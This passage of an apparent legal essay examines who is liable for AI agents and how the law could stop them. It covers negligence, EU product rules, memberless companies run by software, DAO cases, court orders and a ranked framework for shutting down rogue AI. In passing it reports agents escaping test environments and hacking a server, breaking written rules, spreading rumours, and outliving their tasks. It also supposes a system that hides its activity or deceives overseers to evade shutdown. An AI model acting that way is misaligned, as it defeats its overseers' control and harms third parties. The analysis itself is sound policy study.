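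Negligence is the most general basis for liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in an analysis of an AI bill that people in California are responsible for harm they cause through lack of ordinary care in managing their property. Under a common test, proposed by the American judge Learned Hand in 1947, a person is careless if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. By this test, an owner who could have prevented a likely $1 million accident with a spending limit that cost $100 to set up was clearly negligent.

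Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks tort law needs only specific changes to deal with AI. Courts already handle uncertain causes in medical cases, where nobody can be sure whether better treatment would have saved the patient. He would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. But he notes that the law must allow for differences in control. For example, a driver chooses to use a self-driving car, while a hospital patient may not know that an AI system is involved in their care.

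Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, are less optimistic. In their main example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the software, and the user's request was innocent. A copyright owner who wants to hold the user liable for the agents' copying may have to show that the user had the "right and ability to supervise" them. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine a system's goals, predictions and safety features as evidence of what its developers and users did wrong. Their worry seems justified for long chains of agents that belong to several companies, but Herbosch's view is more convincing when one company runs one agent and keeps good records.

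An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if it was careful. An AI system is not an employee, but Mihailis Diamantis argued in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that the law should treat a corporation as employing an algorithm if it controls the algorithm and benefits from it. Such a rule would cover OpenAI's tests fairly easily, but not a developer whose published model is running on a stranger's computer.

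Mukherjee and Chang also point to Roman law, which denied enslaved people legal personality but let them trade with a fund called a *peculium*. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but for other deals connected with the fund he was liable only up to its value. A modern version might limit an owner's liability to the AI agent's budget. This would work well enough for bad purchases, but it would be little help to someone who suffered $1 million of damage from an agent with a $1,000 budget.

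### Pomeranians, wolves and their keepers

An animal cannot be a defendant either, so the victim sues its owner or keeper. Under the usual American rule, someone who keeps a wolf is liable for the harm it does even if the keeper was careful. A dog's owner is strictly liable only if the owner knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was unusually dangerous, although many states have stricter laws on dog bites.

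Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, uses this comparison to classify AI agents by how dangerous they are and whether they have a responsible owner. Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* gives his four examples:

- A Pomeranian does little harm and has an owner. Air Canada's chatbot, which offered a customer a discount the airline did not want to honor, was one.
- A pitbull is dangerous but has an owner, like a military AI system.
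- A fox does limited harm and has no owner. Weinstock's example is an agent that spread false rumors about a programmer who had rejected its code.
- A wolf is dangerous and has no owner, like an agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets and answers to nobody.

"But if a wolf bites you, there's no one to sue," he says. He expects some agents to become like wolves because thousands of layers of other agents may separate them from any person. Others are more like strays because they keep running long after their original task has ended.

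The analogy is useful, but it makes having no owner look like a property of the agent. The agent that spread the rumors probably had an owner, since someone must have set it up and given it a computer to run on, but the programmer did not know whom to sue. Weinstock's idea of a digital dog collar would help people find the owner. A bank's website could refuse any agent that did not identify its owner, so an owner who wanted the agent to be useful would have to register it.

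The rule about known dangers may matter more as incidents accumulate. Johnson quotes the lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who thinks only the first company whose agents escaped and hacked someone could say it had not known this was possible. The argument was about hacking law, where it is weak, because knowing that agents sometimes break into computers differs from knowing that one is doing so now. It is much stronger as an argument for negligence, or for strict liability like that of a dog's owner after the dog's first bite.

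### The manufacturer's control in EU law

The European Union's 2024 product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that manufacturers place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely.

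Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defense for some later defects within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has such control if it supplies or authorizes updates or modifications, or if it can supply updates. It can therefore be liable for a harmful update or for failing to provide one needed for safety.

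The definition comes close to operational control but is broader in that it also covers a manufacturer that can offer an update but cannot install it. Under the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update if the product's owner failed to install it.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data not used for professional purposes. PocketOS would therefore get nothing for its production database. The directive also does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

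Tying liability to control could lead some manufacturers to give up control of their products. A manufacturer that cuts its connection to a product is liable mainly for the product's condition at that point, while one that keeps the connection is also liable for what happens later. A court could discourage manufacturers from cutting the connection by finding that a dangerous AI system was defective from the start if it had no way to receive repairs. The directive allows for such a finding because its test for a defect is based on the safety people are entitled to expect.

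### Laws against blaming the machine

Jake Moffatt, an Air Canada customer, relied on a statement from the airline's chatbot that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. In 2024, the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

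California has since ruled out a related defense by statute. Under AB 316, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*.

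AB 316 is narrower than that description suggests. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or share the fault with others. The developer of an open-weight model could, for example, blame a stranger who removed the model's refusals. The law also does not apply to someone who holds title to a system but did not develop, modify or use it.

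Ohio legislators have considered going further. *H. B. No. 469* would declare that AI systems are not persons and cannot own property or bear liability. Owners would have to "maintain proper oversight and control measures" over any system that could reasonably be expected to affect people's welfare, property or public safety. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission explains that the system's user or owner would be responsible for harm it causes. Calling a system "aligned" would not by itself reduce anyone's liability.

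The bill defines an owner as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system. This definition has little to do with legal title. A company that rents a model and deploys it would be an owner, and so would a developer that had published the weights and no longer had any access to the copies. Read literally, the bill would require that developer to control systems it can't access. A court might avoid this by deciding that "proper" control means whatever is feasible, but then the duty would have no effect on those copies.

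HB 469 is not law and probably will not become law in its present form. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings in October and November 2025 and none later. *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that Ohio still had no substantial AI regulation and that legislators had only until December to pass any. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a similar plan by Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel, who also wants to prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

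Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks existing law should come first. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed it had been following instructions.

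Ferguson's account of the records is too simple. PocketOS's agent broke its written rules, and OpenAI's agents left their test environment without being told to. But a company can still answer for a tool that goes wrong, so Ferguson's conclusion may still hold without that account. Brinsa makes a better argument for the same conclusion, which is that people chose the model, connected it to other systems and gave it credentials, so its power to do harm came from them.

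Ferguson's remarks state enforcement policy, and no court has adopted them. But Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reported on 30 September that the FTC had confirmed an investigation of AI companies. In October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, expects companies to need detailed records of who authorized each task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. If he is right, the threat of liability will at least lead owners to know more about what their agents do.

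### Whether liability makes owners acquire control

Liability can't stop an agent that is already running, but it can give an owner a reason to build controls before deployment. The size of that reason can be estimated. Under strict liability, an owner who cares only about money will pay for a control if

c < q × d × M

Here c is the yearly cost of the control, and d is how much it reduces the yearly probability of an accident. The probability that victims identify the owner and win their case is q. M is the most they could collect, which is the smaller of the full harm and everything the owner has.

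Suppose that a reliable stop mechanism costs $100,000 a year and cuts the chance of a $50 million accident from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. It prevents $400,000 of expected harm a year, so it is well worth having. The owner's own calculation depends on the circumstances:

| Owner | Expected saving from the control | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rich and certain to be found | $400,000 | Yes |
| Rich, with a one-in-five chance of being found and losing in court | $80,000 | No |
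| Certain to be found, but with only $5 million | $40,000 | No |

The economist Steven Shavell analyzed the last case in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People who can't pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to prevent it. One solution is compulsory insurance, which most countries already have for cars. Because an insurer would have to pay for accidents, it could check the owner's controls before anyone got hurt and refuse to cover an agent without a tested way to stop it.

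Even a rich owner who is certain to pay may misjudge the risk. Knight Capital stood to lose its own money in a malfunction, a stronger incentive than any court could have given it, but it still failed to plan for one. Citigroup added its hard block in London only after its accident. Losses and penalties seem to help owners learn from past accidents more reliably than they help them anticipate new ones.

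Liability has the least effect once the means of control are gone. Damages cannot recover a destroyed key or recall every copy of a published model. A court can make the developer pay for publishing it, which may influence the next release but leaves the existing copies running. The prospect of a large award can also do harm by discouraging owners from seeking help. An owner who has lost track of a damaging agent may need a cloud company's help to find it, and asking means admitting whose agent it is.

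### Whether it is fair to blame someone who could not act

Many people think nobody should be blamed for failing to do the impossible. An owner who was locked out of a system while it did damage could not have stopped it, so blame seems misplaced. The usual reply is that the owner could have declined to deploy the system, or could have kept a way to stop it.

Courts have accepted this kind of reasoning about people who lose control of themselves. In 1955 Emil Decina had an epileptic seizure while driving in Buffalo, New York, and his car killed four children. He could do nothing once the seizure began, but New York's highest court held in *People v. Decina* (1956) that prosecutors could charge him because he knew he was prone to seizures and chose to drive alone. A company that deploys an agent it knows is unreliable, with no way to shut it off, is in a similar position.

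The reply works less well for people who did not make that choice. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Mukherjee and Chang note that prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors did charge the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking away from the road, and investigators found that she would probably have avoided the crash if she had been paying attention. But Uber had designed the system so that it would neither brake hard in an emergency nor warn her to do so. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over.

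The kind of liability also matters. Under strict liability, the owner of a wolf must pay for the harm it does, even without a finding of fault, because the owner chose to keep the animal and the neighbors had no say. For the same reason, it can be fair to make an AI company pay for its agents' accidents even if the company took every sensible precaution, but prison or a public finding of fault needs a stronger justification.

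Some people own an agent or the machine it runs on but never chose to deploy the agent, such as a dead operator's heirs or the Cline users on whose computers an attacker installed OpenClaw. It would be fairer to hold them responsible only for failing to act after they learn about the agent and have had a reasonable chance to stop it.

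## Company law: owning the firm that owns the system

Most AI systems that do commercial work belong to companies. The people usually called a company's owners hold shares in it, which give them no title to its property. In *Macaura v Northern Assurance* (1925), an Irish landowner had sold his timber to a company whose shares he and his nominees held, but he insured the timber in his own name. When it burned, the House of Lords held that he could not claim on the insurance because the timber belonged to the company. Likewise, someone who owns every share in an AI developer does not own its models.

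Shareholders may not control the company either. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They classed 44 percent as controlled by their managers, because no shareholder had enough votes to choose the board. The largest shareholder in the telephone company AT&T had less than 1 percent of its shares.

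People could also control a company while owning little of it. Someone with just over half the votes in a holding company, which has just over half the votes in a second company, can control both with only about a quarter of the total investment. With n layers the fraction is about (1/2)ⁿ, so three layers take about an eighth. The Van Sweringen brothers combined this method with others and controlled railroads worth more than $2 billion with less than $20 million.

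Berle and Means used "control" to mean the practical power to choose a company's directors. This differs from operational control of an AI system, since few directors have the credentials needed to operate one.

### From the shareholder to the machine

If a shareholder learns that a company's AI agent is damaging customers' records and wants it stopped, the instruction has to pass through several people.

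| Step | What can fail | Tools | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder to board | Too few votes, or directors who disagree | Votes, removal of directors, lawsuits | Hours for a sole owner; weeks to years in a public company |
| Board to executives | Delay, or executives who hide the problem | Orders, dismissal | Hours to days |
| Executives to engineer | The engineer refuses, has left, or does not know which system to stop | Orders, dismissal, demands for passwords | Minutes if the engineer cooperates; possibly months if not |
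| Engineer to machine | Any of the five conditions of operational control | None in company law | Depends on the system |

Shareholders generally cannot give the board orders about daily business. In the 1906 English case *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate v Cuninghame*, a majority of shareholders voted to sell the company's business, and the directors refused. The Court of Appeal sided with the directors, because the company's rules required a three-quarters majority to overrule them.

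Shareholders with a simple majority of the votes can usually replace the directors, but they may have to wait. In Britain, holders of 5 percent of the votes can demand a meeting. The directors then have 21 days to call it and must hold it within 28 days of giving notice, so it may be seven weeks away. Some American companies elect only a third of their directors each year and allow removal only for misconduct or another good cause. At those companies, majority shareholders may need two annual elections to take over the board.

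A board also needs its staff's cooperation. In November 2023 OpenAI's board exercised its right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Stopping a system is easier than changing who runs the company, because the board may need only one willing engineer with the right access rather than the hundreds of people it takes to keep a company running.

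Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. Boeing's shareholders did so after two crashes of its 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The suit may have made other boards more careful about safety, but it came too late to stop the software, since regulators had grounded the plane within days of the second crash.

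Some owners can avoid this slow route. A parent company that owns all the shares of a subsidiary can often replace its board the same day by signing a document. Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta and also runs it, so he can give the order himself without a shareholder meeting. These cases support the view that ownership usually brings control. However, Zuckerberg's order would not stop the copies of Llama on other people's computers.

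### When a court replaces the managers

If a company is insolvent, deadlocked or run fraudulently, a court can appoint a receiver to take charge of its property. The receiver can give orders to staff, dismiss them, demand passwords and deal with the company's banks and cloud providers. In an urgent fraud case, a judge may appoint one within days, much faster than a contested shareholder vote.

A receiver takes over a company's legal powers but does not thereby learn passwords or keys that only one person knew. The Canadian cryptocurrency exchange QuadrigaCX told a court in early 2019 that its founder, Gerald Cotten, had died and that only he had known the keys to its main stores of currency. The court appointed the accounting firm Ernst & Young as monitor, a role with narrower powers than a receiver's. The next day the exchange accidentally sent 103 bitcoin to wallets that nobody left at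 the company could open. Investigators later found that Cotten had been running a fraud and that the wallets had been nearly empty.

A receiver would have a better chance of stopping an AI agent that runs on a rented server. As the company's representative, the receiver could ask the cloud provider to end the process, which the provider could do without the dead founder's password.

### Bayern's company without members

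So far, every company has had people in charge. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law also allows a company with none. His method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible form whose owners are its "members". Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
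2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs the LLC. It commits the LLC to act as a particular program determines.
3. The founder transfers the program's hardware, and any intellectual property that would get in its way, to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

In Bayern's arrangement, the LLC is the legal person that owns property, makes contracts and goes to court. The program decides what the LLC does but does not become a legal person itself. It need not be sophisticated, and could, for example, broker cloud storage, with a lawyer on retainer to respond to lawsuits. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish persons that law creates, such as companies, from persons it recognizes, such as human beings. They note that wherever the law has ruled on AI systems, it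 has classed them as objects.

Withdrawing the last member is the controversial step. Under a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. New York's statute allows 180 days or another period set in the agreement. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, repeats Bayern's example of an agreement that sets the period at a million years.

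The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so a company without members is no longer an LLC. He also thinks courts would reject a company run by software as an absurd result that no legislature intended. Bayern replies that definitions do not override a statute's working rules, and that several states expressly allow LLCs to exist temporarily without members. Lawyers form memberless "shelf" companies to have them ready for later buyers.

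Bayern argues persuasively that an LLC can exist without members, but the known uses of memberless LLCs are temporary. A judge could accept a shelf company that temporarily has no members and still refuse to read "another period" as forever.

A dissolved LLC continues to exist while someone settles its affairs, which can take years. Bayern also asks what a court would do about past deals. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover who is behind the purchase. They have suffered no obvious legal wrong, and undoing the sale could be unfair to the seller. However, a court could leave the sale alone and still order the company to close.

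### Ways around the membership rule

Bayern has a second design for states that require LLCs to have members. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company then has a member, but no human belongs to either. American corporation law generally stops companies from voting shares in each other like this, but LLC statutes usually contain no such rule. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor who doubts Bayern's reading of the statutes on memberless companies, accepts that the paired version would work.

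A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines 1,000 strangers, each paid a small sum to join an LLC. Its agreement requires 990 votes to change anything, and 20 members have promised to always vote no. At most 980 can vote for a change, so the program's instructions stand.

A court might disregard all these devices and treat the founder as the real owner, especially if the founder still received the profits. But it would first have to learn about them, and operating agreements are usually private. Bayern accepts that legislatures could ban such companies and that a state could seek to dissolve one.

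None of this makes the software harder to switch off, because whoever runs the machine it is on can still end the process. A founder who had kept a password could also stop the program, but would no longer have the right to, because the LLC would own the program and the hardware. Bayern's design removes the people entitled to stop a system, whereas most owners who have trouble stopping one have the right to do so but lack the means.

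### LoPucki's warning about algorithmic entities

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) defines an algorithmic entity as one in which an algorithm makes the decisions without human participation and the human creator can no longer modify it. He warns that companies of this kind would "greatly exacerbate the threat of artificial intelligence".

In LoPucki's view, such entities would be most successful at crime. A program cannot be imprisoned, so the threat of prison would not deter it, and a company would let it open accounts, hire people and trade without revealing that it was a program. A founder might set one up to fund terrorism, harass opponents, manipulate share prices or give money to a favored cause.

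He doubts that governments could prevent this, because they compete to sell company registrations. A company can do business almost anywhere while remaining under the company law of the place where it registered. Registration fees and taxes made up more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005, so a state that added strict checks could lose a lot of money.

Buyers can also hide their identities. LoPucki describes an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents.

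LoPucki thought Congress was unlikely to require companies to report who controls them. Congress did so in the Corporate Transparency Act, enacted in January 2021, and reporting began in January 2024. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the law no longer covered the LLCs that worried him. The exemption suggests he was largely right about the resistance to disclosure.

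His claim that human survival may depend on fixing company law is much harder to accept. A dangerous program could steal an identity or pay a human accomplice, and it would not need an LLC to break into a computer. A company also exposes the program to the law, because a court can freeze a company's bank account more easily than it can seize cryptocurrency whose key is inside a secure enclave.

That advantage shrinks if the program can form new companies. In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could clone themselves to escape accountability while keeping corporate rights. A judgment against one company does not automatically bind another with separate assets, even if both run the same software.

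### Attempts to build companies for AI

No court appears to have ruled on a zero-member company run by software. This is only weak evidence that no such company exists, because one could easily conceal what it was.

The openly planned experiments keep people in charge. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) proposes that an AI system would act through an operating company owned by a holding company that people control. A pilot with EU limited companies is "under development". Brensing wants the arrangement to be transparent and reversible, with the holding company ultimately liable.

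The holding company could normally replace the operating company's managers, which is a clear improvement on Bayern's design. National law may also limit how freely the AI system could act. In Germany, for example, a limited company's managing director must be human. But the pilot would give people operational control only if the holding company also had the passwords or a reliable way to cut the system off.

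Delaware, the leading American state for company registrations, is considering an "Artificial Intelligence Company" (AIC), a legal entity through which an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and be sued, according to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026). The AIC would operate in a regulatory sandbox, a trial under official supervision. *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the company would need only one human. That person's ability to act in an emergency would matter more than their title.

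Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies has met some resistance. James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked the state's governor for documents about it on 26 October, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In November, when the proposal was not yet law, Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) identified transparency as a major unanswered question.

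Other states, including Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, have moved in the opposite direction by banning legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Such a ban might not cover Bayern's company, because the legal person there is an ordinary LLC. The bill before the Ohio Legislature comes closer to covering it, because it would also void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager "or similar role". A founder could argue that nobody had appointed the program to any role and that the company had only agreed to follow its output. A court might well reject that argument, since the program would be doing a manager's job.

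In 2021, Wyoming created a type of LLC for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), such as the group of token holders who vote on parts of Tornado Cash. Under the original law, a DAO could form an "algorithmically managed" LLC only if its smart contracts could be updated.

### Token holders as partners

Many DAOs never register as companies. American courts have still been willing to identify someone who can be sued, although members may assume that without a company there is nobody to sue.

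The founders of bZx, a service for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money, transferred control of it to a DAO in 2021 and told its users that this would help protect it from regulators. The DAO later renamed itself Ooki DAO. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator, sued it for offering illegal trading. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 it lost by default. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* explains that the court accepted that the CFTC had stated enough facts to show that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association under California law. The court ordered the DAO to pay about $644,000 and to shut down its website.

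Customers who had lost money in a theft from bZx brought a separate case, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. In 2023 another California court held that the customers had adequately alleged a general partnership among holders of the DAO's voting tokens. Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The "DAO Jungle" Chronicles* compares this ruling with a similar one in 2024 about Lido DAO, whose service lets people earn rewards by committing their ether to help run Ethereum.

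Andrew Samuels bought Lido DAO's tokens on an exchange and sold them at a loss. According to *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the DAO had raised its first money mainly by selling tokens to the investment firms Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly. Samuels sued the DAO, these three firms and a fourth, Robot Ventures.

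Judge Vince Chhabria let the claim that Lido was a general partnership proceed. The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* quotes his reasoning that Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz had plausibly "jointly carried on the DAO's business for profit" by taking part in governance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) adds that Dragonfly also stayed in the case, while the judge found no allegation that Robot had taken part in governance.

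These decisions establish less than the headlines suggested, because nobody argued Ooki's side and the courts in bZx and Lido assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the Lido court could decide differently once it has seen the evidence.

Each member of a general partnership can usually be liable for all its debts. If a DAO that is treated as a general partnership owes $10 million and has no money, a partner with 0.1 percent of the tokens could face a claim for the full amount, not just $10,000. That partner could try to recover the excess from the others, but many of them may be anonymous.

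Such a partner could not have changed the software alone. A majority of token holders may be able to alter a mutable contract, but even a unanimous vote cannot change an immutable one. People form a partnership by carrying on a business together for profit, whether or not they can stop its software, so members could have to pay for harm from a program that none of them can alter. But a finished, immutable program that nobody profits from would be a weak basis for a partnership, since its users may have no business in common.

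The treatment of Robot Ventures also gives cautious token holders a reason not to vote, even on a proposal to fix a dangerous fault, if voting helps make them partners. Registering the DAO as an LLC would reduce this problem by protecting members who vote. But victims could then claim only against the LLC's assets, unless a member had personally done something wrong.

### Whether company law supplies control

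Company law can give owners control of an AI system if the company still has people with access to it. A majority shareholder can choose the board, the board can choose the staff, and a receiver can replace both. These powers probably work well in most companies most of the time. They let owners decide in advance who will have the passwords and who may shut the system down, but they help much less if an owner starts looking for that person after the damage has begun.

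Courts can use company law to identify a defendant even when nobody has access to the system. They did this in the DAO cases without finding anyone who could switch off the software, and a victim could sue Bayern's LLC even though it has no members. American states generally require every LLC to name a registered agent to accept legal papers on its behalf, but not to name anyone who can stop its software.

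## Court orders, seizures and compulsory kill switches

A court can order a person to return a machine, hand over a password or shut down a server, and it can jail people who refuse. These orders work only if the person is able to obey. American states require an LLC to name someone to accept legal papers, but that person may not be able to stop the LLC's software. Legislators have therefore considered requiring companies to build a kill switch in advance, so that a named party can halt a system quickly.

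### Getting back machines and data

An owner can sue to recover a machine from anyone who wrongly keeps it. American lawyers call this replevin, and a sheriff can collect the machine if the holder won't give it up. Many states allow this before trial if the owner posts a bond, although since *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972) the holder has generally had a right to a hearing first. English courts can also order the machine's return, but if the goods are ordinary they often let the holder pay their value instead, so an owner could receive the full price of a standard server while the agent on it kept running.

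The rules for keeping and recovering physical goods fit data badly. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a company that managed a magazine publisher's subscriber database refused to release it until the publisher paid its fees, much as a garage can keep a car until the customer pays for repairs. The English Court of Appeal held that the company could not keep the database because nobody can physically possess an electronic database. The same reasoning makes it hard to recover data through a claim for the return of goods. New York's highest court took a more flexible approach in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007) and let an insurance agent sue a company that had cut him off from his electronic records. Even under that approach, recovering one copy of a model's weights would not stop other copies from running.

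One of the fastest remedies for an owner whose weights have been stolen is a seizure order under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. If the weights are still secret, an American court can order officers to seize them without warning the holder. The owner must show extraordinary circumstances, for instance that the thief would otherwise hide the material, and must identify where it is. The court must then hold a hearing within seven days.

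Police can also seize hardware with a search warrant, which stops whatever is running on it, including other people's work. When the FBI took equipment from a Dallas data center called Core IP Networks in 2009, the company's chief executive complained that about 50 businesses had lost access to their email and data.

### Injunctions and orders to outsiders

An injunction orders someone to do or stop doing something. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side, and it lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. The order binds the defendant, the defendant's staff, and anyone who knows about it and works with the defendant. A cloud company that only rents out the machine may not be in that group, so whoever wants its help may need a separate legal basis.

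The government can base such an order on the All Writs Act of 1789. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a phone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. The Court found that the company was closely enough connected to the case, that the FBI needed its help, and that the work was easy. An order to stop a process on a rented server would probably meet the same test.

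It is much less clear whether a judge can make a company build a means of control it doesn't have. In 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the request after getting into the phone another way. A judge in Brooklyn had meanwhile refused a similar request, and the courts never settled the question.

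Courts can also give orders to registrars, the companies that register domain names. In February 2008, a federal judge in California ordered the registrar Dynadot to disable wikileaks.org at the request of a Swiss bank whose documents the site had published. Dynadot complied, but readers could still reach the site through its numerical address and through copies under other names. The judge lifted the order two weeks later. An order like this can cut off malware that depends on one domain name, but it would do little to an AI agent that had other ways to communicate.

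Lawsuits usually come after the damage is done. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A judge could require OpenAI to take more care in later tests, which would be valuable, but the agents had already stopped in July.

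### Contempt and the defense that compliance is impossible

Someone who disobeys an injunction may be in contempt of court. Civil contempt is meant to make them obey. A judge can fine a company for each day it refuses to comply, or jail a person until they comply.

In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted that a present inability to comply is a defense to civil contempt, although the person has to produce evidence of it. Fines and jail can't make someone do what they are unable to do. So if nobody can shut down an AI system, a court may still award damages, but it can't coerce anyone into stopping it.

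Judges may find it hard to tell whether someone is unable to comply with an order or is refusing to. Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant, went to jail in 2015 for failing to unlock two encrypted hard drives for investigators. He said he had forgotten the passwords, and the courts did not believe him. An appeals court ordered his release in February 2020, after more than four years, because the law limited such confinement to 18 months. He may have been defying the court throughout, or he may have been jailed for failing to do something impossible.

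People can also make themselves unable to comply. In *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999), a couple put the profits of a telemarketing scheme into a trust in the Cook Islands. When a court ordered them to bring the money back, a clause in the trust removed them as trustees, and they argued that they no longer had the power to obey. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding. It noted that they still had considerable control over the trust and was very skeptical of an inability to comply that they had planned themselves.

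A founder who seals an AI agent's only key inside a secure enclave would be in a similar position, and no ruling on his conduct would open the enclave. If he sealed the key after a court ordered him to stop the agent, or to defeat such an order, a judge could well hold him in contempt. If he sealed it years earlier for a legitimate reason, the defense would probably succeed, though he might still have to pay the agent's victims.

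### Six ways to stop an AI system

The most detailed account of how American authorities could stop an AI system is *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. It ranks the options from most to least precise.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
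| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
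| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data center's operator | Many private companies have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent finds computers abroad |

The rungs match the five conditions of operational control quite well. Rung 1 requires knowledge, rung 3 requires reach over every copy, and rungs 4 to 6 cut off a system that doesn't follow commands. But each rung involves a different party, and none of these parties has to own the system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the same point. It calls whoever has technical control of a switch the "intervention owner" and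 notes that this may not be the technology's developer or owner.

Colgan and colleagues think the higher-numbered rungs would matter when the developer is unwilling or unable to act, has lost its own monitoring and credentials to the system, or can't agree quickly enough that control is gone. These failures may occur together, because a capable system could cause all of them by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge.

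### An agent on leased machines

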